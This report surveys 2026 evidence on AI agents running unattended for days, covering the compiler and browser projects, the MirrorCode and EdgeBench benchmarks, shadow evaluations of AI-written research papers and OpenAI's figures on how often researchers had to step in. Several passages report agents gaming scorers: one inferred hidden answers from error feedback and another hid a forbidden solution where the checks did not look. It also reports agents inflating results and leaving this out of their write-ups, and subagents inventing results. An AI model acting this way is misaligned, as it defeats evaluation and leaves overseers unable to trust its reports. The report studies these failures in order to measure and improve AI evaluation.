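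## Running agents unattended for days

METR's suites contain few tasks longer than two working days, so its time horizons give little direct evidence about how agents perform over several days or weeks. Since early 2026, developers have given agents single large projects and left them running. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how agents at Anthropic wrote a compiler. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin reports that the coding company Cursor had agents build a web browser. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark Epoch AI built with METR, agents recreate existing programs without seeing the source code.

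| Project | Model | Running time | Agents | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 weeks | 16 | Just under $20,000 |
| Web browser | OpenAI models | Close to a week | Hundreds at a time | Not published |
| Copy of gotree, a biology toolkit (MirrorCode) | Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 hours | 1 | $251 |
| One of the largest MirrorCode programs | Not stated | 19 days | 1 | $2,600 |

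### Working past the context window

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Large windows hold about a million tokens. The compiler agents wrote 140 million tokens and read 2 billion, so most of the project's history could not fit in an agent's window.

The simplest remedy is for the model to write a short summary of its work when the window is nearly full, then continue from that summary alone. But a summary can drop a requirement. Suppose a user says at the start that a program must never alter customers' original files, and a summary written in the ninth hour lists the failing tests but omits this instruction. Every later summary starts from that one, so the agent may overwrite the files on the second day without having decided to ignore the instruction.

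*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark by researchers at the Chinese company ByteDance, gives agents at least 12 hours per task. On 42 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 with a million-token context window led the same model with a 200,000-token window by 5.8 points out of 100 after two hours, and by 4.4 points after 12. Both versions could keep notes in files, but the notes didn't make up for the smaller window. The gap narrowed slightly over time, which suggests that the damage from summarising doesn't accumulate, at least over half a day.

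Notes in files can outlast any one session. In the compiler project, each session began with no memory of earlier ones. The agent read the progress files, chose a task, worked on it and updated the notes. A loop then started a new session. Agents stuck on a bug often kept a list of failed approaches so the next session wouldn't repeat them. The method's weakness is that an agent starting a new session has little choice but to rely on the notes. If an agent records that the parser is finished when it handles only the cases in the tests, agents in later sessions will build on the error.

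Zhu and colleagues tried a similar loop, in which a new session took over the same files at least every two hours. Over 14 tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 43.4 points with the loop and 42.6 in one continuing session. The loop raised its score on nine tasks and lowered it on five, including a drop from 72 to 53 on writing a compiler for an invented language. On a different set of 17 tasks, Opus 4.8 reached 43.0 points in one 12-hour run, while the best of six separate two-hour attempts, each starting from scratch, averaged 36.1. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, but keeping an agent's work and notes seems to matter more than keeping the same session.

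Fresh sessions can also help when agents drift from the goal or fixate on one approach. Lin found that agents did both, and that Cursor still had to restart them from time to time.

Agents also tend to stop too soon. A model that has solved part of a long problem will often report back and wait for a reply. Lin found that Claude Opus 4.5 stopped earlier than GPT-5.2 and took shortcuts when it could. Carlini dealt with this by making the loop endless, and the EdgeBench software blocks an agent's attempts to quit early. But an endless loop has no way to detect when the job is finished, and some of Cursor's agents ran for far too long.

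### Dividing the work

At first, Cursor gave all its agents equal status. Each claimed a task by locking it in a shared file. Agents held locks too long or failed to release them, and twenty agents did about as much work as two or three. Cursor then dropped the locks and rejected an agent's update if the file had changed since that agent last read it. That was more robust, but the agents made small, safe changes and none took on the hard problems, so they kept working without moving the project forward.

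Giving the agents separate roles worked better. Planners studied the code and created tasks, each worker carried out only its own task, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Hundreds of workers could then add to the same code with few conflicts.

The 16 compiler agents also used locks but had no planner. They worked well for a long time, probably because the compiler's test suites contained hundreds of unrelated failures, so each agent could take a different one. This stopped working when the agents moved on to the Linux kernel, which is effectively one giant task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes.

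Adding more agents had stopped helping until Carlini found a way to divide the problem among them. He wrote a test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, a mature compiler that already builds Linux correctly, and a random remainder with the new compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault was in the files the new compiler had built, and the agent could narrow it down by handing more of them back to GCC. This let each agent look for a different bug.

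### Steering by tests

An unattended agent needs a way to tell whether its last change helped. Carlini spent most of his effort on this, because agents work to pass whatever tests they are given, and a faulty test leads them to solve the wrong problem. Near the end of the project, new features often broke old ones, so he added automatic checks to block such changes.

He also had to design the tests around the model's weaknesses. Long printouts fill the context window, so the tests print a few lines and write the rest to a file. The model can't track time and will spend hours running tests instead of making progress, so he added an option that runs only 1% or 10% of them.

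An agent can also pass a task's tests without completing the task, and a long run gives it more chances to find a flaw in the scoring. While developing EdgeBench, Zhu and colleagues asked an agent to predict how fluid flows past a cylinder. After each submission, the scorer returned the size of its error on each case. Over more than 400 submissions, the agent used those errors to work out the hidden answers, put them in a table and got a perfect score of 1.000. The best attempt that actually modelled the physics scored 0.165. In another task, an agent found that the anti-cheating checks skipped one folder and moved a forbidden solution into it. The researchers revised or dropped the affected tasks, but admit that their safeguards don't stop every attack of this kind.

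### The compiler and the browser

The finished compiler has about 100,000 lines. It can build a working Linux kernel for three kinds of processor and compile large programs such as the PostgreSQL database. It also passes 99% of most compiler test suites. Opus 4.5, the previous model, could write a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project.

Carlini reports that the compiler can't compile every project and that, even with all its optimisations on, its output is less efficient than GCC's with all of them off. Its own assembler and linker, which handle the last steps of building a program, were still buggy. An early stage of booting Linux on ordinary PCs requires code that fits into 32 kilobytes, but the compiler's output took more than 60, so it hands that stage to GCC. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults and mostly failed, because fixes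 tended to break other things. He concluded that the project had nearly reached the limit of what Opus 4.6 could do.

Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler tools, later reviewed the code. Programmer Simon Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* quotes his verdict that it resembles "a competent textbook implementation", the sort a strong team of undergraduates might produce. That is impressive for two weeks and $20,000, but the description also closely fits work that follows a well-known design.

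The agents wrote over a million lines of code for the browser, but the amount of code is a poor measure of whether it works. Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, quotes Cursor's chief executive as saying that the browser "kind of works" after a week without human intervention. Willison, in a post reprinted in Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), found that it drew Google's home page mostly correctly, but with a garbled tab name, wrongly styled buttons and a huge plus sign floating next to one of them.

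Cursor's other projects may be better evidence of useful work. Agents spent over three weeks moving the company's product from one interface framework to another, adding 266,000 lines of code and deleting 193,000. The result passed the automatic checks but still needed careful human review. In a smaller project, an agent made video rendering 25 times faster, and Cursor accepted the code into its product.

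### Rebuilding existing programs

MirrorCode gives the agent an exact goal, which is to write a copy of a program that produces exactly the same output as the original on hundreds or thousands of tests. The agent never sees about a third of these tests. It can run the original program as often as it likes, with any input, and it gets the documentation and some sample tests, but no source code or internet access. Epoch AI counts a program as solved only if the copy passes every test.

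The benchmark has 25 target programs. Claude Opus 4.7's best-known result is its copy of gotree, which has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, or 80 to 680 hours, to write such a copy, while the model took 14 hours. Its best copies passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. This counts as a failure, although the copies missed only one unusual case in a rarely used command, and few employers would object to that.

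At the launch in June 2026, Opus 4.7 led with 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Every model still failed the most complex programs. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes the developers' estimate that the leading models a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could rebuild only simple programs such as a calendar tool.

The targets are open-source programs, so the models have probably seen some of the original code during training. Epoch AI screened for memorised code and found that models had rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorisation and failed to rebuild some that did. Memorisation therefore can't explain most of the results, though it may have raised the scores.

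### Do agents keep improving?

EdgeBench comes closest to measuring this directly, because it records an agent's score throughout the run. Of its 134 tasks, 39 are in science and machine learning and 36 are in software engineering. The rest cover optimisation, professional work, mathematical proofs and games. One task is to rewrite the version-control program git in another programming language, and another is to locate the source of groundwater pollution from a few noisy well readings. Human experts' recorded effort averages 57.2 hours per task, or about seven working days, with a maximum of 320 hours.

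Agents work in one sealed environment and submit results to another, which holds the hidden tests and returns a score or comments. The evaluators also score the work at regular intervals without telling the agent. Zhu and colleagues ran five models on every task, normally with three 12-hour runs per model. Including longer runs and side experiments, they collected about 38,000 hours of interaction.

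Individual runs are jagged, with long flat stretches and sudden jumps, but the average over all tasks closely follows a smooth curve, which the researchers call log-sigmoid:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

S(t) is the best score the agent has reached after running for time t. S_max is the ceiling that the score approaches, t_mid is the time the agent takes to get halfway there, and β sets how sharply the score rises. The curve is S-shaped when time is plotted on a logarithmic scale.

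The published averages for Opus 4.8 at two, four and eight hours determine the curve's three constants, which are a ceiling of about 54 points, a halfway time of about 50 minutes and a β of about 1.06. The table compares that curve with the measured scores and extends it to three days.

| Running time | Measured score | Score from the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 39.0 | 39.0 |
| 4 hours | 45.7 | 45.7 |
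| 6 hours | 48.1 | 48.4 |
| 8 hours | 49.8 | 49.8 |
| 10 hours | 50.9 | 50.7 |
| 12 hours | 51.3 | 51.3 |
| 24 hours | — | 52.8 |
| 72 hours | — | 53.8 |

Agents keep improving, but their scores level off early. Opus 4.8 earned three quarters of its 12-hour score in the first two hours. If the curve holds, another 60 hours would add only 2.5 points. The last two rows are an extrapolation, but Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern in 28-hour runs on 80 tasks and 72-hour runs on 18.

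They explain the curve by treating a task as a network of small gains in which each gain makes others easier to reach. A program that runs at all, for example, makes debugging possible. If x is the share of the reachable score that the agent already has, progress per unit of logarithmic time is

dx / d(log t) = β x (1 − x)

The agent has little to build on early, when x is small, and little left to gain later, when 1 − x is small. Time is logarithmic because, in this theory, each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching the agent has to do.

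The levelling-off is much better established than the theory. Three other S-shaped curves fit almost as well, with typical errors of 0.40 points compared with 0.39, while a line that never levels off had an error of 0.72. The researchers also warn that the ceiling may rise if longer runs make new kinds of progress possible, and that the curve can fail when a task has strong bottlenecks. A research project has such a bottleneck when all other work depends on one decisive experiment.

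In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 had to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. It made 224 submissions in 12 hours and raised its best score from 42.8 to 67.0, though only 27 of the submissions improved that score by at least 0.1 points. The biggest jump came in the fifth hour, after the feedback had shown which part of the analysis was weakest. Much of the gain came from adjusting parameters until the output matched. The final analysis reproduced one detector's signal very well but scored below 45 on both charts of the signal's frequency over time. The researchers say it still lacked a coherent method from start to finish.

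Human experts may not level off the way agents do. Zhu and colleagues cite a study of a long programming contest in which agents plateaued while strong human competitors kept improving. That is only one contest, and people might plateau later too.

Newer models learn faster. On 18 tasks where all models began with similar scores, the gain in the first two hours was eight times as large for GPT-5.5 (April 2026) as for GPT-5-Codex (September 2025). Across the leading models, this gain doubled about every three months, close to the rate at which METR's time horizons double. However, a large gain in the first two hours doesn't mean that a model would still be improving on the third day.

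### What took the supervisor's place

The compiler run doesn't meet any of the five pass marks. No one was on hand to answer the agents' questions, but Carlini watched for mistakes, wrote new tests when he found them, and rescued the agents when they got stuck on Linux. Under the strict rule, each of these is an intervention. Cursor's browser apparently needed no rescue, but a browser that "kind of works" isn't finished. A single run couldn't establish a success rate anyway.

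MirrorCode is the strongest evidence for mark B, which requires agents to complete half of all 40-hour software tasks without help. Even the low estimate for gotree is twice that length. But the 56% score also covers the benchmark's small programs, so it doesn't give the success rate on those that would take a person 40 hours or more. Agents have very probably met mark A on this kind of work, and quite possibly mark B, because stronger models have come out since June. None of these runs shows the 80% success at 40 hours that mark C requires. EdgeBench can't show whether agents have met any of the marks because it awards partial scores instead of passes. Marks D and E require experts to assess research.

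In all the successful runs, something that already existed could replace much of the supervision. Running the original gotree shows instantly and without error what the copy should do in any given case. GCC served the same purpose for the compiler, and the test suites also divided up the work. Cursor's agents had a working product to preserve when they changed its framework. In the gravitational-wave task, the agent submitted work for scoring about once every three minutes, far more often than any human supervisor could respond. Willison had predicted that existing test suites would be "the cheat code" for building a browser with AI.

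Agents can now work for days on a task when a finished reference defines the result and they only have to work out how to reach it. They are weaker at noticing requirements that nobody wrote down, which a human supervisor would normally do. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from Cognition, which sells a coding agent, grades whether code works and whether a project's maintainers would accept it. The best listed model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. Cognition reports that models have trouble respecting unstated constraints and foreseeing the long-term effects of their changes, so people have to step in. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

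## Testing agents on whole research projects

A research project rarely comes with a finished product to copy, so evaluators need another way to judge an agent's work on one. In 2026 two groups gave agents questions that human researchers had recently answered, withheld the answers, and compared the agents' work with what the humans had achieved.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test by Epoch AI. Agents had to invent a post-training technique that beat a strong existing method. Post-training is the stage in which a developer refines a language model after its initial training on large amounts of text. Epoch AI compared the results with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither of the two models tested had seen the recent paper describing SDPO.

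Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used two papers that nobody outside the research teams had seen, both submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave an agent each paper's central question and asked the original authors to review what it wrote, a method they call shadow evaluation. One paper, which they call Personas, studies how the characters that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The other, TabPFN, is about models that make predictions from tables of data. For that paper, the agent had to design a detector that warns when new data no longer resemble the old, such as when a model that predicts loan defaults is given a kind of applicant missing from its records.

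| | Epoch AI's test | Shadow evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Described by | Owen and Bye | Kirgis and colleagues |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 4.8, then GPT-5.6 Sol on one question |
| Resources for each run | 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors (GPUs) | Six days, $3,000 of model use and credits for GPUs |
| Internet access | No | Yes |
| Standard | SDPO's improvement over the existing method | A paper worthy of a top AI conference |
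| Result | 15% of the improvement for Sol, no real improvement for Fable 5 | Both Opus 4.8 papers rejected, with 2 and 1 points out of 6 |

### What the agents produced

On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and when Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times, the figure fell to 15%. If SDPO had raised a score from 50 to 60, Sol's method would have reached only 51.5 in about the same time. That gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement. Anthropic's models may be better at this than the result suggests, since Kirgis and colleagues note that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research.

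In the shadow evaluations, the reviewers criticised the choice of data and experiments, the lack of a new contribution and the writing. The Personas paper did best on originality, with 3 points out of 4. The TabPFN agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

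The agents did produce a few minor findings that interested the original authors. Other researchers had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly in general. The Personas agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect.

Both tests set a very high standard. SDPO was published because it worked, and most human attempts to beat a strong training method probably fail too. The researchers behind the two NeurIPS papers had months and used far more computing. Neither test included a human team with the same question and budget, so we don't know how people would have done. The results show that the agents fell short of successful human research, but they don't show whether a competent researcher would usually get more done in a week.

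### Where the projects went wrong

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, requested reviews through websites and email, and typeset the finished papers. When four rented machines kept crashing because a system folder was missing, the TabPFN agent found and fixed the fault. Kirgis and colleagues had asked their collaborators for predictions beforehand, and nine of the 11 who answered on this point expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

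Both reviewers also thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents relied on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, and they dropped ideas after experiments too weak to rule them out. If a small experiment detects a real effect only one time in three, an agent that drops every idea after one failed experiment will discard two thirds of the ideas that work. The agents also started with their most ambitious idea, so each rejection left them with a less interesting one.

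The agents moved on far too quickly. The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The TabPFN agent failed to build its detector. It rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours, then spent most of its remaining time on a paper arguing that such a detector could not exist.

Feedback didn't fix the projects' problems. The agents had access to a separate AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and in 15 rounds of revision it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that human experts made later, but it listed them among minor complaints, and the agents gave all its comments similar weight. They usually responded by narrowing a claim or adding a caveat without changing the experiments, whereas the agent in the compiler project changed its code when a test failed.

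A person in that position might have started again. The agents could have done this by handing the question to a fresh copy of the model that knew nothing of the failed approaches. They routinely used such copies for other jobs, but rarely to restart. The test may have encouraged them to carry on, since they had to produce a paper and had no way to report that the project had failed.

The agents had plenty of resources left for another attempt. Opus 4.8 used just over a third of its model budget on Personas and 40% on TabPFN. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models learn how long work takes from human writing and underestimate their own speed.

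The agents also lost track of instructions as the days went by. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, over the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

The rerun with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that these faults aren't specific to one model or its scaffold. Sol worked on the TabPFN question in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, and it also ran weak experiments and made no new contribution. It did find real data that had changed over time, whereas Opus 4.8 had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. Sol made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the $3,000 in just over two days and having no money for the nearly 100 hours that remained.

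Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about the cause. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others think the agents committed to one view too early. The cause affects how soon the problem might go away. A scaffold that forces a fresh start every two days could help if agents commit too early, but it would do little if they lack creativity. The researchers did ask Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold after their pilot runs, but it made sweeping changes based on a single example and didn't fix the main problems.

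These results come from two papers and five runs, including two pilots. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and some leaders of the study were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The researchers disclose this and have released the reviews and much of the other evidence. Bias could not easily explain the exceeded page limits or the unspent money. The models' age is a more serious limitation, because both developers have since released stronger ones.

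### Whether the write-ups can be trusted

An agent that fails and admits it is much more useful than one that fails and reports success. In Epoch AI's test, both agents, Fable 5 and Sol, reported inflated results. They repeatedly trained nearly identical models, so that a useless method could look better by luck. If scores from identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 points above the true level. Both agents acknowledged in their working notes that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that it was rerunning "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

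The Opus 4.8 agents behaved much better. They abandoned their initial claims, which would have made more attractive papers, when the evidence contradicted them. They also supplied code for reproducing every result. Copies of the model that they had delegated work to invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent caught every case because it was instructed to check their work.

The difference may come from what each test rewarded. Epoch AI asked for a higher score, which an agent can get by luck, while Kirgis and colleagues asked for a paper that would survive expert review. The models and scaffolds also differed, so this is only a guess. Either way, a manager can't assume that an agent's report is accurate, and checking the experiments behind a week-long project could take much of the time saved by delegating it.

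### Tests of judgment alone

Designing AI evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments, the two judgment tasks in METR's November 2026 update, specifically test the kind of judgment the agents lacked. Designing an evaluation is a reasonable proxy for the early part of a research project, when researchers have to decide what to measure and what would count as an answer.

Newsroom America reports that METR's employees considered none of the designs from the design task useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach a level METR calls "borderline above the bar". Both can be true if a design can clear the bar without being useful. For example, a design could be coherent and workable but measure nothing that METR wants to know. The article doesn't define the bar, so this rating is weak evidence that a model could do this part of a researcher's job.

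The models' ratings have improved from a year earlier, when METR rated them "clearly below the bar". Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. A scale that rates models as above or below a bar has no natural unit, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from it.

Models may be better at judging research than at doing it. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. The AI reviewer in the shadow evaluations also recognised that the papers weren't good enough. If models can reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts as the reward in reinforcement learning, much as they use automatic tests for code, and research ability might then improve quickly. However, both papers deserved rejection, as Kirgis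 and colleagues point out, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

### Research with checkable answers

Agents do much better at research when a program or a proof can show whether they have succeeded. Kirgis and colleagues list several AI research tasks on which agents have beaten human experts, including speeding up the training of models about the size of GPT-2 and using weaker models to train stronger ones. Claude Fable 5, which got almost nowhere in Epoch AI's test, set a speed record for training an image classifier to 94% accuracy on one GPU. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that the model was also unusually good at exploiting gaps in the rules.

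Epoch AI's task also had a numerical score, so being checkable isn't enough. How quickly and clearly each attempt is scored probably matters too. Someone trying to shorten a very short training run can test a change almost immediately. A new post-training method may need hours of computing before its score is informative, and random variation can hide a small gain.

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder.

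In October, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which refutes two standard assumptions in theoretical computer science. The 3SUM problem asks whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. Known methods took time roughly proportional to n², and the assumption was that no method could lower the exponent. The second assumption set the same kind of limit, at n³, on finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. The new exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a list of a million numbers, the 3SUM improvement is

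n² / n^1.9992 = n^0.0008 ≈ 1.011

or about 1%, before counting any extra work the new method needs. The practical gain is negligible, but the theoretical consequences are large because researchers had used these assumptions to argue that many other problems are hard.

People contributed to both results. Erdős posed the first question, and computer scientists had stated the other two precisely long before the model worked on them. Outside experts checked the disproof of the conjecture. Vassilevska Williams wrote in a note on the October paper that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which she and Alman then simplified and strengthened. The exponents in the published paper may therefore partly reflect their work.

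No person had made either discovery, so there is no human completion time with which to place them on METR's scale. But people had known about Erdős's question for 80 years, and a skilled newcomer would very likely have needed at least a working week to answer it. AI systems can clearly do original research that is far too hard for most people.

The discoveries are weaker evidence about autonomy. Companies announce successes, but calculating a success rate also requires knowing how many problems their models failed to solve. Experts assessed the work here, as Mark D requires, but Mark D also requires success on half of all such projects without intervention, which two famous results can't establish.

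The need for a proof in mathematics also keeps an agent from making the mistakes that spoiled the shadow evaluations. The TabPFN agent tried six ideas, failed with each and wrote a paper claiming that what it had attempted was impossible. A mathematician who did that would have no proof of impossibility and nothing to publish. In experimental research, a weak negative result can look like a finding, and it takes judgment to see that the experiment was inconclusive.

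### When the model already knows the answer

While Epoch AI was finishing its report, OpenAI and Anthropic released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model in the test by partly rebuilding SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO in its write-up, but it had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several experiments gave disappointing results.

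Neither model was inventing a method, so their scores can't be compared with those of Sol and Fable 5 as a measure of progress. But neither fully solved the task, despite knowing a method that worked. Fable 5 also failed to match the original paper's score when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. Carrying out a known idea is therefore difficult in itself, at least for this kind of experiment.

The same problem will affect any test built on a published discovery. A fair question may become useless within three months, and readers could easily mistake the higher scores that follow for a large improvement in research ability. The Personas paper is now also public, so its question is no longer safe to use with future models.

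### Designing a fair test

A better test could combine the two designs and add the human comparison that both lacked.

1. Take questions from unpublished work. The original researchers should write each question without hinting at the answer, as they did for Kirgis and colleagues. Once the work becomes public, the question can no longer test newer models.
2. Fix the time, the money and the computing power in advance, and let the agent see how much remains. Deciding how to spend a budget is part of research, so the tester shouldn't do it for the agent.
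3. Give the same question and computing budget to a human team that is new to it, and record its working hours. Chan and colleagues recommend randomised comparisons between people and AI, though they warn that these take much more effort than benchmarks.
4. Let both sides report that the project failed. An employer would rather have an honest page about a dead end than ten pages defending it.
5. Ask several specialists to review the papers without knowing who wrote them. An editor may first have to put all the papers into one style, because the agents' dense prose would give them away.
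6. Rerun the main experiments before accepting the numbers. Epoch AI found the inflated scores only by checking the submissions closely.
7. Record everything a person does during the run, including repairs to the software.

The shadow evaluations show why the last item matters. Kirgis and colleagues intervened three times, to fix a fault in the scaffold, to give the agents another 24 hours after the papers had failed their own reviews, and to ask for a rewrite because the text was so hard to follow. Only the repair was unrelated to the quality of the research. The other two interventions would have ruled out a pass under mark D even if the reviewers had accepted both papers.

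Blind review can give inconsistent results. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A second round of review would have rejected roughly half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and mention only the successes. If each of ten weak papers has a 10% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one gets in is 65%. Sakana, an AI company, entered three AI-written papers at a conference workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. This result is more informative than an acceptance reported on its own because we know how many papers the company entered.

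Reviewers who don't know the authors may also know less about the question. The original researchers have spent months on it and can see at once whether a paper makes progress, but they may prefer their own approach. The simplest solution is to collect both kinds of review and publish them separately.

The test also needs many more than two projects. An agent that succeeds half the time would fail two projects in a row a quarter of the time, so two rejections alone can't show that Opus 4.8 misses mark D. If an agent succeeded on ten of 20 projects, its true success rate would probably be between 30% and 70%. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, 20 human attempts of 40 hours each would cost $40,000. Twenty agent runs at $3,000 each would add $60,000, before paying for reviewers and experiments. AI companies and many governments could easily afford that.

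Finding suitable questions may be harder than paying for the test. Mark D concerns work that takes a person 40 hours, while the questions in the shadow evaluations came from projects that took months, so an agent could fail all of those questions and still pass mark D. Questions of the right size might come from inside larger projects, such as whether an unexpected result is real and which experiment would settle it. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay on the study, describes plans to repeat the shadow evaluations regularly. Including some week-long questions would make the results much easier to compare with METR's time horizons.

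## Counting how often researchers have to step in

Staff at AI companies give agents real research tasks every day, so the companies don't have to invent any. Company records can also show how often someone had to correct or rescue an agent. OpenAI has published the most detailed figures.

### The research intern

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026. That September, its report *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met the goal. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

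This definition sets no success rate and doesn't limit how much direction a person may give. An agent could meet it and still miss all five pass marks.

People were giving a lot of direction. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had involved at least one intervention. Suppose researchers handed over 100 such tasks and 60 succeeded, fewer than 30 of them without help. The success rate would be 60% if rescued tasks count, but less than 30% under the strict rule in the pass marks. The intervention figure also counts a one-line correction the same as an afternoon of debugging.

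The most widely quoted number in the report is that agents did 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every day of human labour by mid-August. OpenAI calculated this by dividing the agents' total running time into eight-hour days, so it doesn't measure output, although Fortune (2026) described it as more than three days of research output for each day that a human researcher works. By October the figure was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, or about 46 hours, equivalent to about two agents running around the clock. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

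The kind of work the agents did is more informative. OpenAI sorted their output using a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Every kind of work grew between January and August, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning remained a very small share.

Some of OpenAI's teams held office hours to help researchers whose experiments had broken. Several saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. This is only an anecdote, but it's fairly good evidence that agents are useful for troubleshooting, since the researchers could still have asked a colleague.

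### Success without help

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) estimated how often agents finished delegated tasks without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results for two ranges of human time.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
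| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success varied even more between kinds of technical work at the same company. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. This 54-point gap is more than twice the improvement on two-to-four-hour tasks over seven months.

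Whether 79% is good enough depends on which kind of failure is more common. A false alarm takes a few minutes of a researcher's time, but a single missed fault could waste an expensive training run.

OpenAI also interviewed its researchers, who still criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex had helped generate key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. That is a small sign that agents have begun to contribute ideas as well as labour, though we can't tell from the researchers' accounts how much prompting the agents needed.

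An agent that often needs human help can still be very valuable. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. If a team's output is proportional to its size, this implies that six people with agents get as much done as ten without, or about 1.7 times as much per person. The question was hypothetical, and people may be poor judges of their own productivity. But agents could provide this much benefit and still fail more than half of the longer tasks when left alone.

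### How OpenAI scored the tasks

OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the outcomes. It grouped tasks by how long they would take a person, using estimates rather than measured times. If the estimates assume someone who already knows OpenAI's code, the same tasks would count as considerably longer on METR's scale.

For the September report, OpenAI used only tasks whose actual outcome it could establish, leaving out those the classifier marked as uncertain. It also dropped any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users from the chart of success rates over time. Leaving out uncertain tasks can make the reported success rate very different from the true one. Suppose that of 100 tasks, 40 clearly succeed, 30 clearly fail and 30 are uncertain. The reported success rate would be 57%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%.

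Judgment tasks are probably overrepresented among the uncertain cases. If an agent fixes a crashing script, the next run shows whether the fix worked. If it analyses an experiment and the researcher reads the analysis and moves on, there may be no way to tell whether the analysis was right. The published rates therefore probably describe checkable tasks better than judgment tasks.

Some errors also become apparent only after the task has ended. On October 6, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. A classifier run on the first day might have counted all 17 as successes.

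OpenAI changed its method between the two reports. Both columns of the November comparison use the new method, so they can be compared with each other but not with the September charts.

A bigger problem is that researchers choose what to delegate. They presumably don't delegate jobs they expect an agent to fail, in which case the 46% success rate is higher than agents would achieve on a random sample of research tasks of the same length. The effect on the trend is harder to predict, because the success rate could rise as researchers learn which jobs agents do well, or fall as they trust agents with harder jobs, regardless of whether the agents improve. OpenAI warned that changes in what people delegate may have affected the comparison.

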